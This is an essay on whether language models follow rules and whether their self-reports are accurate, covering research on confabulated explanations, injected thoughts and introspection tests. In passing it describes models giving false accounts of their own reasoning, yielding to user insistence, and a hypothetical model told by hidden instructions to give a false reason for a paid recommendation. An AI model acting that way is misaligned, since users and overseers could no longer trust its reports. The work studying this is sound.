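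A machine built to add has a limited size, and its parts can melt or slip. Kripke thought that nothing in the physical object determines whether a result is a malfunction, because that depends on what the designer intended. For example, if a C program stores the sum of 200 and 100 in a variable that holds whole numbers from 0 to 255, the rules of the language require the value to start again from 0 after 255, so the result is 44. If the program was supposed to add up a customer's bill, the programmer has made a mistake, but the processor has not malfunctioned.

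On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein concluded that no fact about the woman in isolation makes her mean addition by "plus". Other people credit her with meaning addition because her answers usually agree with theirs. Simon Blackburn objected that a whole community has also worked out only a limited number of sums, so the sceptic can ask the same question about all of us. Nobody has found an answer to the sceptic that most philosophers accept. But in practice we distinguish mistakes from unusual rules, and we can ask what evidence we use to do so.

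### Sums with more than eight digits

Suppose a language model adds correctly when the answer has up to eight digits but usually goes wrong when the answer is longer. With random sampling switched off, the model gives one answer to each question, so it perfectly computes the function that assigns to each question whatever the model answers. Calling this function the model's own kind of addition would explain nothing, just as it explains nothing to say that an agent maximizes a reward function that gives the maximum reward to whatever the agent does.

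The pattern of errors is more informative than any single error. Suppose an engineer asks two models for 60,000,000 + 70,000,000 several times in different words. The first answers 130,000,000, then 13,000,000, then 140,000,000. The second always answers 30,000,000, and when she asks it for 99,999,999 + 2, it answers 1. The second model's answers match those of an eight-digit odometer, which returns to zero after 99,999,999.

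The first model seems to be failing to carry out a method reliably, as in the long repetitive tasks that Raju and Netrapalli studied. The second model could be following a legitimate rule, much as people do when they add five hours to nine o'clock and get two. But its answers so far fit equally well with a defect that makes it lose everything beyond the eighth digit.

### Text that people cannot read

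The engineer could at least read what both models wrote. Models can also use some text that looks like nonsense to people, which might seem better evidence of norms we do not share.

In "Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs" (2025), Keyu Duan and colleagues studied strings that people find incomprehensible but from which models can still extract the content of ordinary sentences. Models trained to follow instructions using an unreadable version of a set of instructions did about as well as models trained on the readable version. Their average win rate was 49.71 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model chooses the better of two answers, with a correction for length. The strings were also useful to more than one model and for more than one task.

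Duan and colleagues found that the models ignore the noise in these strings and work out the meaning from the remaining words, much as people do when they read a smudged letter. The strings stand for ordinary sentences, and we can translate them once we know which sentence each one stands for, so they are closer to a code than to an untranslatable language. The experiment also does not show that a model treats any of these strings as a misuse, as English speakers would treat "the cat on is mat the".

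Kaya Stechly and colleagues found nearly the opposite in "Beyond Semantics" (2025), where the content of text that reads as reasoning mattered surprisingly little. They trained networks to find routes through mazes. The training examples included the solution to a maze and a trace of how A*, a standard search procedure, finds it. Each step in a trace has an exact meaning, such as adding a square to the list of places to explore, so software could check whether it was correct.

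Networks trained on correct traces solved considerably more mazes than networks trained only on solutions, but they sometimes produced an invalid trace and then the right route. Networks trained on traces unrelated to the mazes they accompanied did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

The network probably was not using the steps in those traces as reasons. This is much more likely than its having a bizarre norm by which facts about one maze are reasons for taking a route through another. The steps may have helped in some other way, for example by giving the network more computation before it answered. The networks were trained for a single task, so the result does not show that a general-purpose model's written reasoning is equally irrelevant to its answers. But it does show that an interpreter cannot assume that a step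 is a reason just because it reads like one. She can test this by replacing the step with a different one and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

### What would favour another norm

The engineer can make similar changes to test whether the second model follows the odometer rule. She should first check that its answer is stable. If the model gives 30,000,000 whether she writes the sum in digits or words, and whether it concerns money or grains of rice, the answer does not depend on the phrasing. With a model whose answers keep changing, like the earlier one, she has no rule to test. But a stable answer is not enough to show that the model follows the rule, because a broken machine can give the same wrong answer every time.

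Self-correction would be better evidence, because it separates what the model does from what it treats as correct. Suppose the model occasionally writes 130,000,000, then checks its work and, unprompted, changes the answer to 30,000,000. It would be treating the ordinary sum as a slip. The Azande do something like this when they discard the verdict of two dead chickens. The engineer would have to make sure that the checking affects the answer, since a model can learn from human writing to write "let me check that" out of habit. She could insert different kinds of wrong answers into its working and see whether it changes them all to the answer the odometer rule requires.

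She should also test whether the model extends the rule to cases it is unlikely to have met. On an eight-wheeled odometer, turning back 20 from 10 gives 99,999,990. If the model gives this answer to 10 − 20 and treats multiplication the same way, a rule about numbers explains its behaviour better than a fault in the last step of addition. If it answers −10, she should suspect a fault, or at most a rule that covers only addition.

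Finally, the model should respond to good criticism more than to bad. Many language models give way when a user insists that they are wrong, so agreement alone is weak evidence. Suppose the engineer makes a hundred objections that are correct by the odometer rule and a hundred that are not. A model that accepts 90 of the correct objections and 10 of the incorrect ones is distinguishing between them, while one that accepts 90 and 85 is mostly just agreeing. She should also tell the model that she wants the ordinary total. If it then answers 130,000,000, it can follow both rules and had misunderstood which one she meant.

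None of this would refute Kripke's sceptic, who could always invent another function that fits every result. But it would give the engineer the kind of evidence we ordinarily use to decide that a person means addition. If the model passed, the engineer could say that it was following another norm. An accountant who had asked for an ordinary total could still call 30,000,000 wrong, because she would judge it by the standard of her task.

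The engineer can run most of these tests only because she can state the rule. If a model followed a norm that no person could state, she could not predict its answers to new questions or tell good objections from bad, and its output might look to her like the scattered errors of the first model. If two models continued unreadable strings in the same way and corrected the same departures in each other's output, they would be unlikely to agree by chance, but they could still have the same defect, because developers train many models on much of the same text. She would have stronger evidence of a norm if the two models had learned from separate texts and still made the same corrections.

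## What it means to call a self-report confabulated

A self-report is an output in which a system describes its own states, reasons or processes. If the engineer who tested the odometer model had asked it how it got 30,000,000, its answer would have been a self-report. Critics often dismiss such reports as confabulated, like the claim to have looked up the Sydney Harbour Bridge in a city archive.

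### What the charge assumes

Someone who calls a self-report confabulated makes three claims, and each assumes something about the speaker. The claims are that the report is false or has no proper basis, that the speaker lacked access to what it describes, and that the speaker was not trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose a model recommends a hotel and, when the user asks why, answers that it was the cheapest. If it was not the cheapest, the answer is false. Even if it was, the answer may be false as an explanation, because the model may have recommended the hotel for being at the top of the list. A critic who calls the explanation false has to read it as naming a cause and needs evidence of what the cause was. She can call it ungrounded without knowing the cause, if she shows that the model did not base it on any information that could have revealed the cause.

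The claim about access assumes that the speaker could have been in a better position to know. A user can see from the conversation record that nobody searched an archive. The explanation of the hotel recommendation is harder to check, because the network computed the recommendation first and then the explanation, with the recommendation in its context window. Experiments are needed to determine whether the explanation draws on anything from the earlier computation besides the text.

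People who confabulate, unlike people who lie, do not intend to deceive. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature does not intend to deceive either, but only because it has no intentions. If language models have no intentions either, saying that a model did not intend to deceive adds nothing to the charge of confabulation. If models do have intentions, the critic needs evidence about those intentions. Suppose the hotel's owner has paid for the recommendation, and hidden instructions tell the model to give price as the reason. The instructions are in the context window, so the false explanation does not come from lack of access. Either the model or the company that wrote the instructions is deceiving the user.

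### Identical stockings

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the best-known evidence that people give explanations of this kind. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

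In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When the students later had to name a detergent, having memorised this pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected word doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

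Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly have caused the response, rather than by remembering how it came about. Their best evidence was that people who had only read descriptions of the experiments predicted much the same influences as the participants had reported, so the participants seemed to have no information that an outsider lacked. Plausible guesses are often right. A driver who says he stopped because the light changed is probably correct, even if he worked this out the same way the shoppers did.

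The two psychologists admitted some weaknesses in their studies. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who named his mother's detergent may have been partly right about why, because the word pair may have been only part of the cause.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper, it argues, may know that she compared the stockings and judged the last pair to be the finest, without knowing that its position made her judge it so. This supports her account of what she did, but not her denial that position mattered, because that denial was a claim about causes.

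### A shovel for the chicken shed

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* traces the idea that we are blind to much of what leads to our decisions back to split-brain patients. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains, usually to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of them, known as P.S., a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. Each half of the brain receives what is on the opposite side, so the left half, which produced his explanations, saw only the claw.

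P.S. then had to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When the researchers asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The evidence for confabulation is unusually good here because the researchers controlled what each half of P.S.'s brain saw. But the right half had seen the snow, so the claim that P.S. lacked access to his reason for choosing the shovel identifies him with the half that talks. A critic of a language model makes a similar choice about who the speaker is when she compares what the persona reports with what the network computed.

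### Reasons for the wrong photograph

People with intact brains can also explain choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice, but in three of the 15 trials he used a conjuring trick to give them the one they had rejected.

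*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87 per cent of these swaps at the time, and that 70 per cent were still undetected after the experiment. Some of the reasons participants gave were true only of the face they had not chosen. For example, a man might pick a woman without earrings and, after the swap, say he chose her for her earrings, which did not cause his choice.

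The researchers also compared the reasons people gave for real choices and for swapped ones. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, they found no significant difference in features such as certainty, specificity, emotion and complexity. Listeners therefore cannot rely on how an explanation sounds to judge whether it is true, and this applies to a chatbot's explanations as well. But the result doesn't show that people also make up their ordinary reasons, since an honest witness who remembers a robbery correctly can sound just like one who remembers it wrongly.

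Some participants may have registered more than they reported. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people covertly detect swaps. They still defended the wrong photograph. A critic can fairly ask a language model to explain its own behaviour accurately, but she cannot assume that ordinary speakers usually do so.

### How a model added 36 and 59

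Usually, nobody can compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built an approximate copy of the network from simpler units, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these units affected one another and the output.

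Researchers found two paths running in parallel when the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a number near 92. The other found the last digit, having in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the two paths give the right answer without carrying a one.

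The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word and followed up with "Briefly, how did you get that?" It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced how the model had produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same units as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add as training gradually adjusted its internal numbers, and nothing required its explanations to match its method. In Nisbett and Wilson's account, the shoppers also drew on common knowledge of what usually explains a choice.

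The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the network does. They could check some of their findings by intervening in the network. In one test, the model had to work out the year in a citation from the journal's volume number, which also involved adding a 6 and a 9. When the researchers replaced the units for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as they expected. This shows that the path for last digits affects the model's answers, but it is harder to prove that no part of the network carries a one.

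Other networks add in other ways. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a model that splits a sum into smaller ones and solves them in parallel. For 6 + 8, it separately works out the remainders when the answer is divided by 2, by 5 and by 10. But some small networks trained to add learn to carry, so "I carried the one" could be true of one of them and false of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### A cause or a justification

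The arithmetic in the model's explanation is correct. Teachers often ask "How did you get that?" because they want a pupil to show that the answer is right. A woman who knows by heart that twelve twelves are 144 might reply that ten twelves are 120 and two more twelves make 144. She is giving a justification, and nobody would accuse her of confabulating because she had remembered the answer instead of calculating it.

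We can read the model's answer in the same way. It is correct as a justification of 95, but if the tracing is right, it is false as a report of what caused the model to output 95. Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a failed report and conclude that the model lacks insight into its own ability. The past tense in "carried the 1" favours their reading, but people also use the past tense for justifications, so the researchers' question doesn't establish which of the two the model was giving.

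A clearer question would specify whether the user wants a justification or a cause. To request only a justification, the user could ask, "How can I check that 95 is right?" To ask about the cause, the user could write, "I know that 95 is right. What steps led you to it just now? If you cannot tell, say so." If the model still answers this second question by saying that it carried the one, it is no longer plausible to read its original answer charitably as a justification. If it answers that it cannot tell, but that adding in columns confirms the result, it can at least distinguish the two questions, and its original answer may well have been a justification.

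Asking the better question shows what the model is claiming, but not whether the claim rests on access to its own processes. Developers can train a model to answer that it cannot observe those processes. A later model might also describe the two parallel paths correctly because its training text included the research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, just as a patient could describe his own brain activity after reading about his scan.

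A model's mistakes can also help check whether it uses the method it claims to use. Suppose it sometimes answers 85 to 36 + 59. It could have forgotten to carry the one, or it could have roughly estimated the sum as 88 instead of 92 and then chosen the closest number ending in 5. Testing the model on 31 + 54 can distinguish these explanations because that sum involves no carrying. If the model sometimes answers 95 instead of 85, a bad estimate could explain the error, but a forgotten carry could not.

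Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, used errors in this way, along with evidence from inside the networks. A model that writes the answer to 147 + 255 from left to right has to choose the hundreds digit first. The hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so it needs the ones to know whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. Baeumel and colleagues found that models look only one digit ahead, which works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more. If a model claims to add from the right and carry, but makes most of its mistakes on sums like 147 + 255, they are evidence against its report.

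### Reports that a speaker can make true

Many self-reports are about what the speaker believes, wants or intends. The philosopher Victoria McGeer has argued that such statements are partly commitments, because people regulate their behaviour to fit what they have said about themselves. Suppose a man tells his friends that he has given up meat. If he orders a steak the next day, they can hold him to his word, and he can either change his order or take back the claim. On this view, we trust him about his intentions largely because he can make what he says true, rather than because he has observed his mind accurately.

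Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people can come to like a rejected option more after being misled into thinking they chose it. The man who praised the earrings was wrong about why he had picked a photograph, but his statement that he likes earrings may become true. Perhaps he adjusted his preferences to match what he had said, or defending the photograph simply made it more familiar.

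The view does not help to justify the claim to have carried the one, because nothing the model does later can change how it got 95. It applies better to a statement such as "I put price before comfort", from a model booking a long trip. The user can check whether the next 20 bookings fit the statement. She can also make the same requests in a conversation where the model has not made it. If the model books equally cheap rooms there, the statement at most described a tendency the model already had. If it books cheap rooms only after making the statement, the statement has affected its behaviour, as a commitment should.

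That effect usually lasts only as long as the statement stays in the context window. When the user opens a new conversation, the model may book a luxury suite because it has no record of the statement. A person who forgets a promise has still made it, and his friends can remind him. The user can also remind the model by pasting in the old conversation, but then she has to keep track of the statement herself. Software that saves notes between conversations would help. Developers could also train the model to choose cheap rooms in every conversation, but then the training, rather than the statement, would explain why it books them.

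Besides memory, there is a difficulty about responsibility. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that assertions and promises always create commitments to other people, and that when a chatbot makes them, nobody properly takes on those commitments. It also argues that treating the chatbot as someone's proxy does not close this gap. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz also doubt that chatbots are the kind of agent that can apologise, since an apology involves taking responsibility and repairing trust. If these papers are right, 20 cheap bookings show that the user can rely on the statement about price, but not that anyone owed her those bookings.

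### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Most public discussion concerns chatbots' false statements about the world, such as invented court cases. People usually call these hallucinations, though some prefer "confabulation" or "bullshit". Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words. They treat the words as metaphors, which are supposed to explain something unfamiliar by comparing it to something we understand. A metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, nobody can say which parts correspond, or we do not understand the supposedly familiar thing well enough.

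Pantsar and Fabry make a strong case against the word "hallucination". People hallucinate when they have a perceptual experience without anything there to cause it, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences. Producing a sentence is also more like acting than perceiving, so the comparison would be poor even if chatbots had such experiences.

"Bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for talk that is indifferent to the truth. Lying is different because a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* applies the word to ChatGPT, on the ground that it only tries to produce humanlike text. On this view, its true statements are bullshit too, so the word doesn't help a user tell which answers are wrong. Pantsar and Fabry object that a chatbot has no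 agenda that it could mislead anyone about.

Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) avoids that objection by attributing the intent to the designers, who build a system to impress people without taking enough care that its output is true. Pantsar and Fabry point out that a similar proposal changes the subject from the chatbot's output to its developers. This change helps in deciding whom to blame, but it does not explain why a chatbot gets one date right and another wrong.

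The argument in Scientific American also relies on the claim that there is little reason to connect a chatbot's outputs with any internal representation. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku provide such a reason. The model correctly answered "Austin" when it had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its internal units for Texas with units for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also asked which sport someone called Michael Batkin plays. The model guessed pickleball when it was simply continuing text, but as a chat assistant it answered that it could find no definite record of him. Frankfurt's description fits the guess much better than the refusal.

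Pantsar and Fabry complain that "confabulation" has too many meanings, from a symptom of dementia to the everyday explanations of healthy people. They add that if it means a false memory of one's own past, chatbots cannot confabulate, because they have no personal experiences to remember. They also note that people confabulate partly to make sense of their own lives. In the abstract of the version published in *Synthese* in 2026, they mention only "hallucinating" and "bullshitting" as popular metaphors.

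"Confabulation" has several meanings, but the word can still be useful if the writer picks one. A writer who defines it by lack of access does not have to credit the model with a personal past or a need for meaning. The closest human example is then the shopper with the stockings rather than a patient with memory loss.

Pantsar and Fabry would rather call a mistaken output "wrong" or "factually incorrect". Those terms are enough for a false date, but for the claim to have consulted the city archive, they leave out that the software had no means of consulting anything. Any similar claim from the same system would be equally worthless as evidence, even if the accompanying date was right. The word "confabulation" isn't necessary to explain this, but it makes the explanation shorter.

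In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison argued that new users needed that blunt warning more than they needed the right term. People remember such a warning, but it may lead them to check the wrong thing. A user who suspects a lie will look for a motive, and will probably find none behind the claim about the archive. She would learn more by checking whether the chatbot could search an archive.

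## Whether self-reports track a model's internal states

A model's claims about what happened inside its network are harder to check than its claim to have searched an archive, because the user sees only text. Researchers have tested such claims by changing something inside a model or in how it runs, then checking whether its self-report changes too. They disagree about what a self-report must do to count as introspection, and the same report can meet one standard but not another.

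### Reading a thermometer

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a light standard. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and a causal process connects that state to the report. This process may include text the model has already written. They accept this because some philosophers think people also learn about their own minds partly by observing themselves, as when a man realises he is jealous from how he has been behaving.

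In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this would count too many reports as introspection. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He reads it and correctly says that he has a fever. The fever caused the reading, which caused his report, but anyone else in the room could have learned of the fever in the same way. Song and her colleagues therefore require privileged access, which means that the process behind the report must be more reliable than any process that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The standard limits computation because an engineer with enough computing power could measure almost anything in a network.

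*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a self-report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. The state must influence the report internally, rather than through text the model has already produced. Finally, the network must register the fact about its state before or while it produces the report. Suppose a researcher stimulates neurons that make a model output "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that is now the most likely next word. The report would be true even if nothing in the network had recognised the state, so it could fail the fourth condition.

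The table applies the standards to three reports, assuming that each is accurate.

| Report | Causal link from state to report | Privileged access | Lindsey's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a language model", learned in training | No | No | Not grounded |
| "My temperature is high", inferred from a sentence the model has just written | Yes | No | Grounded, but not internal |
| "I am thinking about love", because stimulated neurons favour the word | Yes | Probably | Internal, but without recognition of the state |

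Lindsey admits that he has only indirect evidence for the last of his conditions.

### Elephants at high temperature

Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and explain how it wrote it. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Other parts of its account could be read charitably. For example, its claim to have chosen a rhyme scheme might describe how the first rhyme influenced the later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan think the model was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work, so they do not count the account as introspection.

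They were more impressed by reports about the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. If the network gives one token a probability of 80 per cent and another 20 per cent, the software picks them at those rates when the temperature is 1. The rates become about 94 and 6 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, and about 67 and 33 per cent at 2.

When asked directly, Gemini 1.0 Pro usually denied having a temperature. Comșa and Shanahan then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and use the sentence to judge whether the model's temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and judged the temperature to be low because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote, "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and judged the temperature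 to be high. These reports meet the light standard because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence led to the judgment. Comșa and Shanahan offered them as illustrations and did not measure how often such judgments are right.

Song and colleagues repeated the test in June 2025 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft), sometimes specifying that it should be factual or crazy. All four models nearly always judged their temperature high after writing a crazy sentence and low after writing a factual one, regardless of the actual setting.

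They then gave the same sentences and prompts to other models. If a model has privileged access to its temperature, it should judge that temperature more accurately than another model can. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were, and neither kind of judgment was more accurate than guessing. So these reports failed even the light standard, which requires accuracy.

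A model's network does not receive the temperature setting, but at a high temperature the software often picks tokens that the network had given a low probability. A model that compared the text with its own earlier predictions would therefore have had evidence in this test that other models lacked. The four models either did not make this comparison or did not use it to answer the question.

### Predicting one's own answers

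Earlier evidence for privileged access came from a different task. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's responses. The first model's predictions were more accurate. Comșa and Shanahan point out that the advantage was small and held only for short tasks.

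It is also unclear what kind of access the result shows. If someone asks a man whether he would laugh at a joke, he can tell himself the joke and see whether he laughs. His friends cannot do this for him, but he need not observe any state of his mind beforehand. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a similar point about Binder's models, which might run through the response and report the result. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling and to reserve "introspection" for access to current states.

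Another study suggests that similarity between models can be mistaken for privileged access. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald compared models' answers about grammar with the probabilities that models assign to text. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. According to Lindsey's summary, models were better at predicting models that resembled them, but had no further advantage when predicting themselves. An identical twin might guess a woman's answers better than a stranger could, without any access to her thoughts.

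### Injecting a thought

Lindsey tested self-reports by creating the state that the model was supposed to report. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Lindsey chose 50 words at random, asked a model to tell him about each one, and recorded its activations just before it answered. For "bread", he subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a list of numbers, v, that represents bread. In a separate conversation, he could then add this pattern to the activations, h, at one layer. The number α sets the strength of the injection:

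new activations = h + αv

Before doing so, he told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect something before mentioning the concept. Without the last requirement, a model could succeed by inferring the injection from its own text. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "like my typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked that this was odd.

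Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials at the injection layer and strength that worked best. The released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. All of these models are now several versions behind the best ones.

To check whether an injection makes a model more likely to answer yes to any question, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Opus 4.1 did not answer yes more often. Another prompt let the model talk about any concept it liked after answering no, so that it didn't have to claim to detect a thought in order to talk about an injected concept such as bread. It still detected 18 per cent of injections.

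With these rates, a yes is much more informative than a no. Suppose a model reports a fifth of all injections and never raises a false alarm. In 100 trials, half of them with an injection, it will answer yes 10 times, always correctly, and no 90 times, 40 of them wrongly. (A hundred trials without a false alarm would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.) After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting an injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

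### Mostly apples

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Excluding incoherent replies, Qwen detected between 4 and 54 per cent of injections and Llama between 4 and 32 per cent, depending on the layer. Neither model raised a false alarm, though there were only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer.

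When Qwen named the wrong concept, it named "apple" about three quarters of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If they could partly read the injected pattern, we would expect near misses instead, such as "toast" for "bread". Even the right answers may not come from reading the pattern, because adding a pattern for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread anyway. Lederman and Mahowald therefore think that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people guess at the causes of their own choices.

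In another version, the researchers wrote the injected word into the conversation as if the model had already said it. At one layer, this led Qwen to name the concept correctly 24 per cent of the time, up from 6 per cent. Detection rose less than naming at every layer, so a model can get better at naming a concept without getting much better at noticing the injection.

Their other controls show that even detection rates need careful interpretation. At many layers, an injection made the models just as likely to claim that *another* model had received an injected thought, which they had no way of knowing. At one of the layers where this did not happen, a strong injection still led Qwen to claim 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported its own injections more often than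 it made either of these claims, so there was a real effect, but some of the yes answers probably came from a readiness to agree with strange questions.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) studied how an open model, Gemma 3 27B, detects an injected concept. They found a group of units that pushes the model towards answering "no" by default. Other units in the layers soon after the injection respond to it and suppress that group. The model names the concept mainly through different machinery in later layers, which would explain why it can detect an injection and still name the wrong concept.

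The models' tendency to answer no seems to come partly from training. Developers train models to refuse some requests, which may also train them to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed a pattern of activity associated with refusal, detection rose from 11 to 64 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7 per cent. Lederman and Mahowald found related evidence in trials where their models denied an injection. The middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as they did without an injection, but later layers reversed this. A denial by one of these models is therefore weak evidence that its internal state is normal.

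Training can also make these reports more accurate. Before Gemma had any training as an assistant, it reported a thought about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. The developers of a different model have released versions from each stage of its training, and the ability to detect a thought first appeared after they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Gemma was most reliable when it replied as the usual assistant. When Macar and colleagues presented the exchange as a conversation between Alice and an AI called Bob, it confabulated. A result about the assistant persona may therefore not hold for another character that the same network produces.

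### Told to be obsessed

Singh and colleagues question whether detecting an injection is evidence of introspection in the strong sense. In their view, introspection requires both privileged access and "second-order computation", meaning that the network must represent something about its own representations, such as that one of them is abnormal. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large would often be right, but it would not be monitoring its states in this sense.

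Singh and colleagues also point out that in Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual in exactly the trials where he had made an injection. A model that detected only that something was odd would have given the same answers as one that detected the injection itself. To separate these possibilities, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

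When the only choices were an injected thought and no disturbance, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B behaved much as Claude had, but they also reported injected thoughts in many gaslight trials. When the researchers added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and chose the injected thought too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish injected thoughts from manipulated text.

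This is strong evidence against the claim that these models recognise injections as such, but weaker evidence against the claim that they notice something about their state. A man who wakes up dizzy can be right that he is dizzy without knowing whether flu or his new pills caused it. Telling a model that it is obsessed with bread presumably changes its activations too, so the model may correctly detect an unusual state but be wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from, and that the injection test requires privileged access, because an injection leaves no trace in the prompt.

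It remains unclear whether the units that suppress Gemma's default "no" represent the network's state as unusual or merely react to it. A smoke alarm also goes off when the air changes, but nobody thinks it represents its own condition. Singh and colleagues cite the work on Gemma as a first step towards the evidence they want, which would have to show a separate process whose function is to monitor other processes.

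*Latent Introspection* (2026) responds to the challenge without claiming to meet it. It describes a replication with a Qwen model in which the researchers made the injection only while the model was processing the first turn of the conversation. They looked for signs of detection in both the model's answers and the probabilities of those answers. They leave open whether the signal they found would distinguish an injection from a matching change to the prompt.

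### Sorting sentences and chasing a score

Singh and colleagues make a more damaging criticism of a test that does not involve injections. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had divided sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels and found that it could label new ones. The sentences described everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates her.

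But the groups often reflected the sentences' meaning or wording, so the model could have sorted the sentences as any reader would. For some groupings, a simple classifier given only the words did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues used groups that still depended on the activations but were unrelated to the sentences' moral content, the model did barely better than always giving the more common label. The original success is therefore not evidence of privileged access.

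Ji-An and colleagues had also claimed that models can control their activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, designed a stricter test of this. They adapted a technique in which a person tries to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing that its size depends on a particular pattern of brain activity. In their version, a model had to repeat the same sentence every turn and try to raise a score. A classifier calculated the score from the model's activations, for example by estimating how positively the model represented the sentence. Someone reading the conversation could not tell what the score measured.

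In one condition, more positive representations received higher scores. In another, the scale was reversed, so activations that scored 70 in the first condition scored 30. In a third, the scores were random. The researchers tested four open models in 50-turn sessions, using sentences about feelings, morality and facts. They measured both the activations and the model's own judgment of each sentence, such as whether it was positive or negative.

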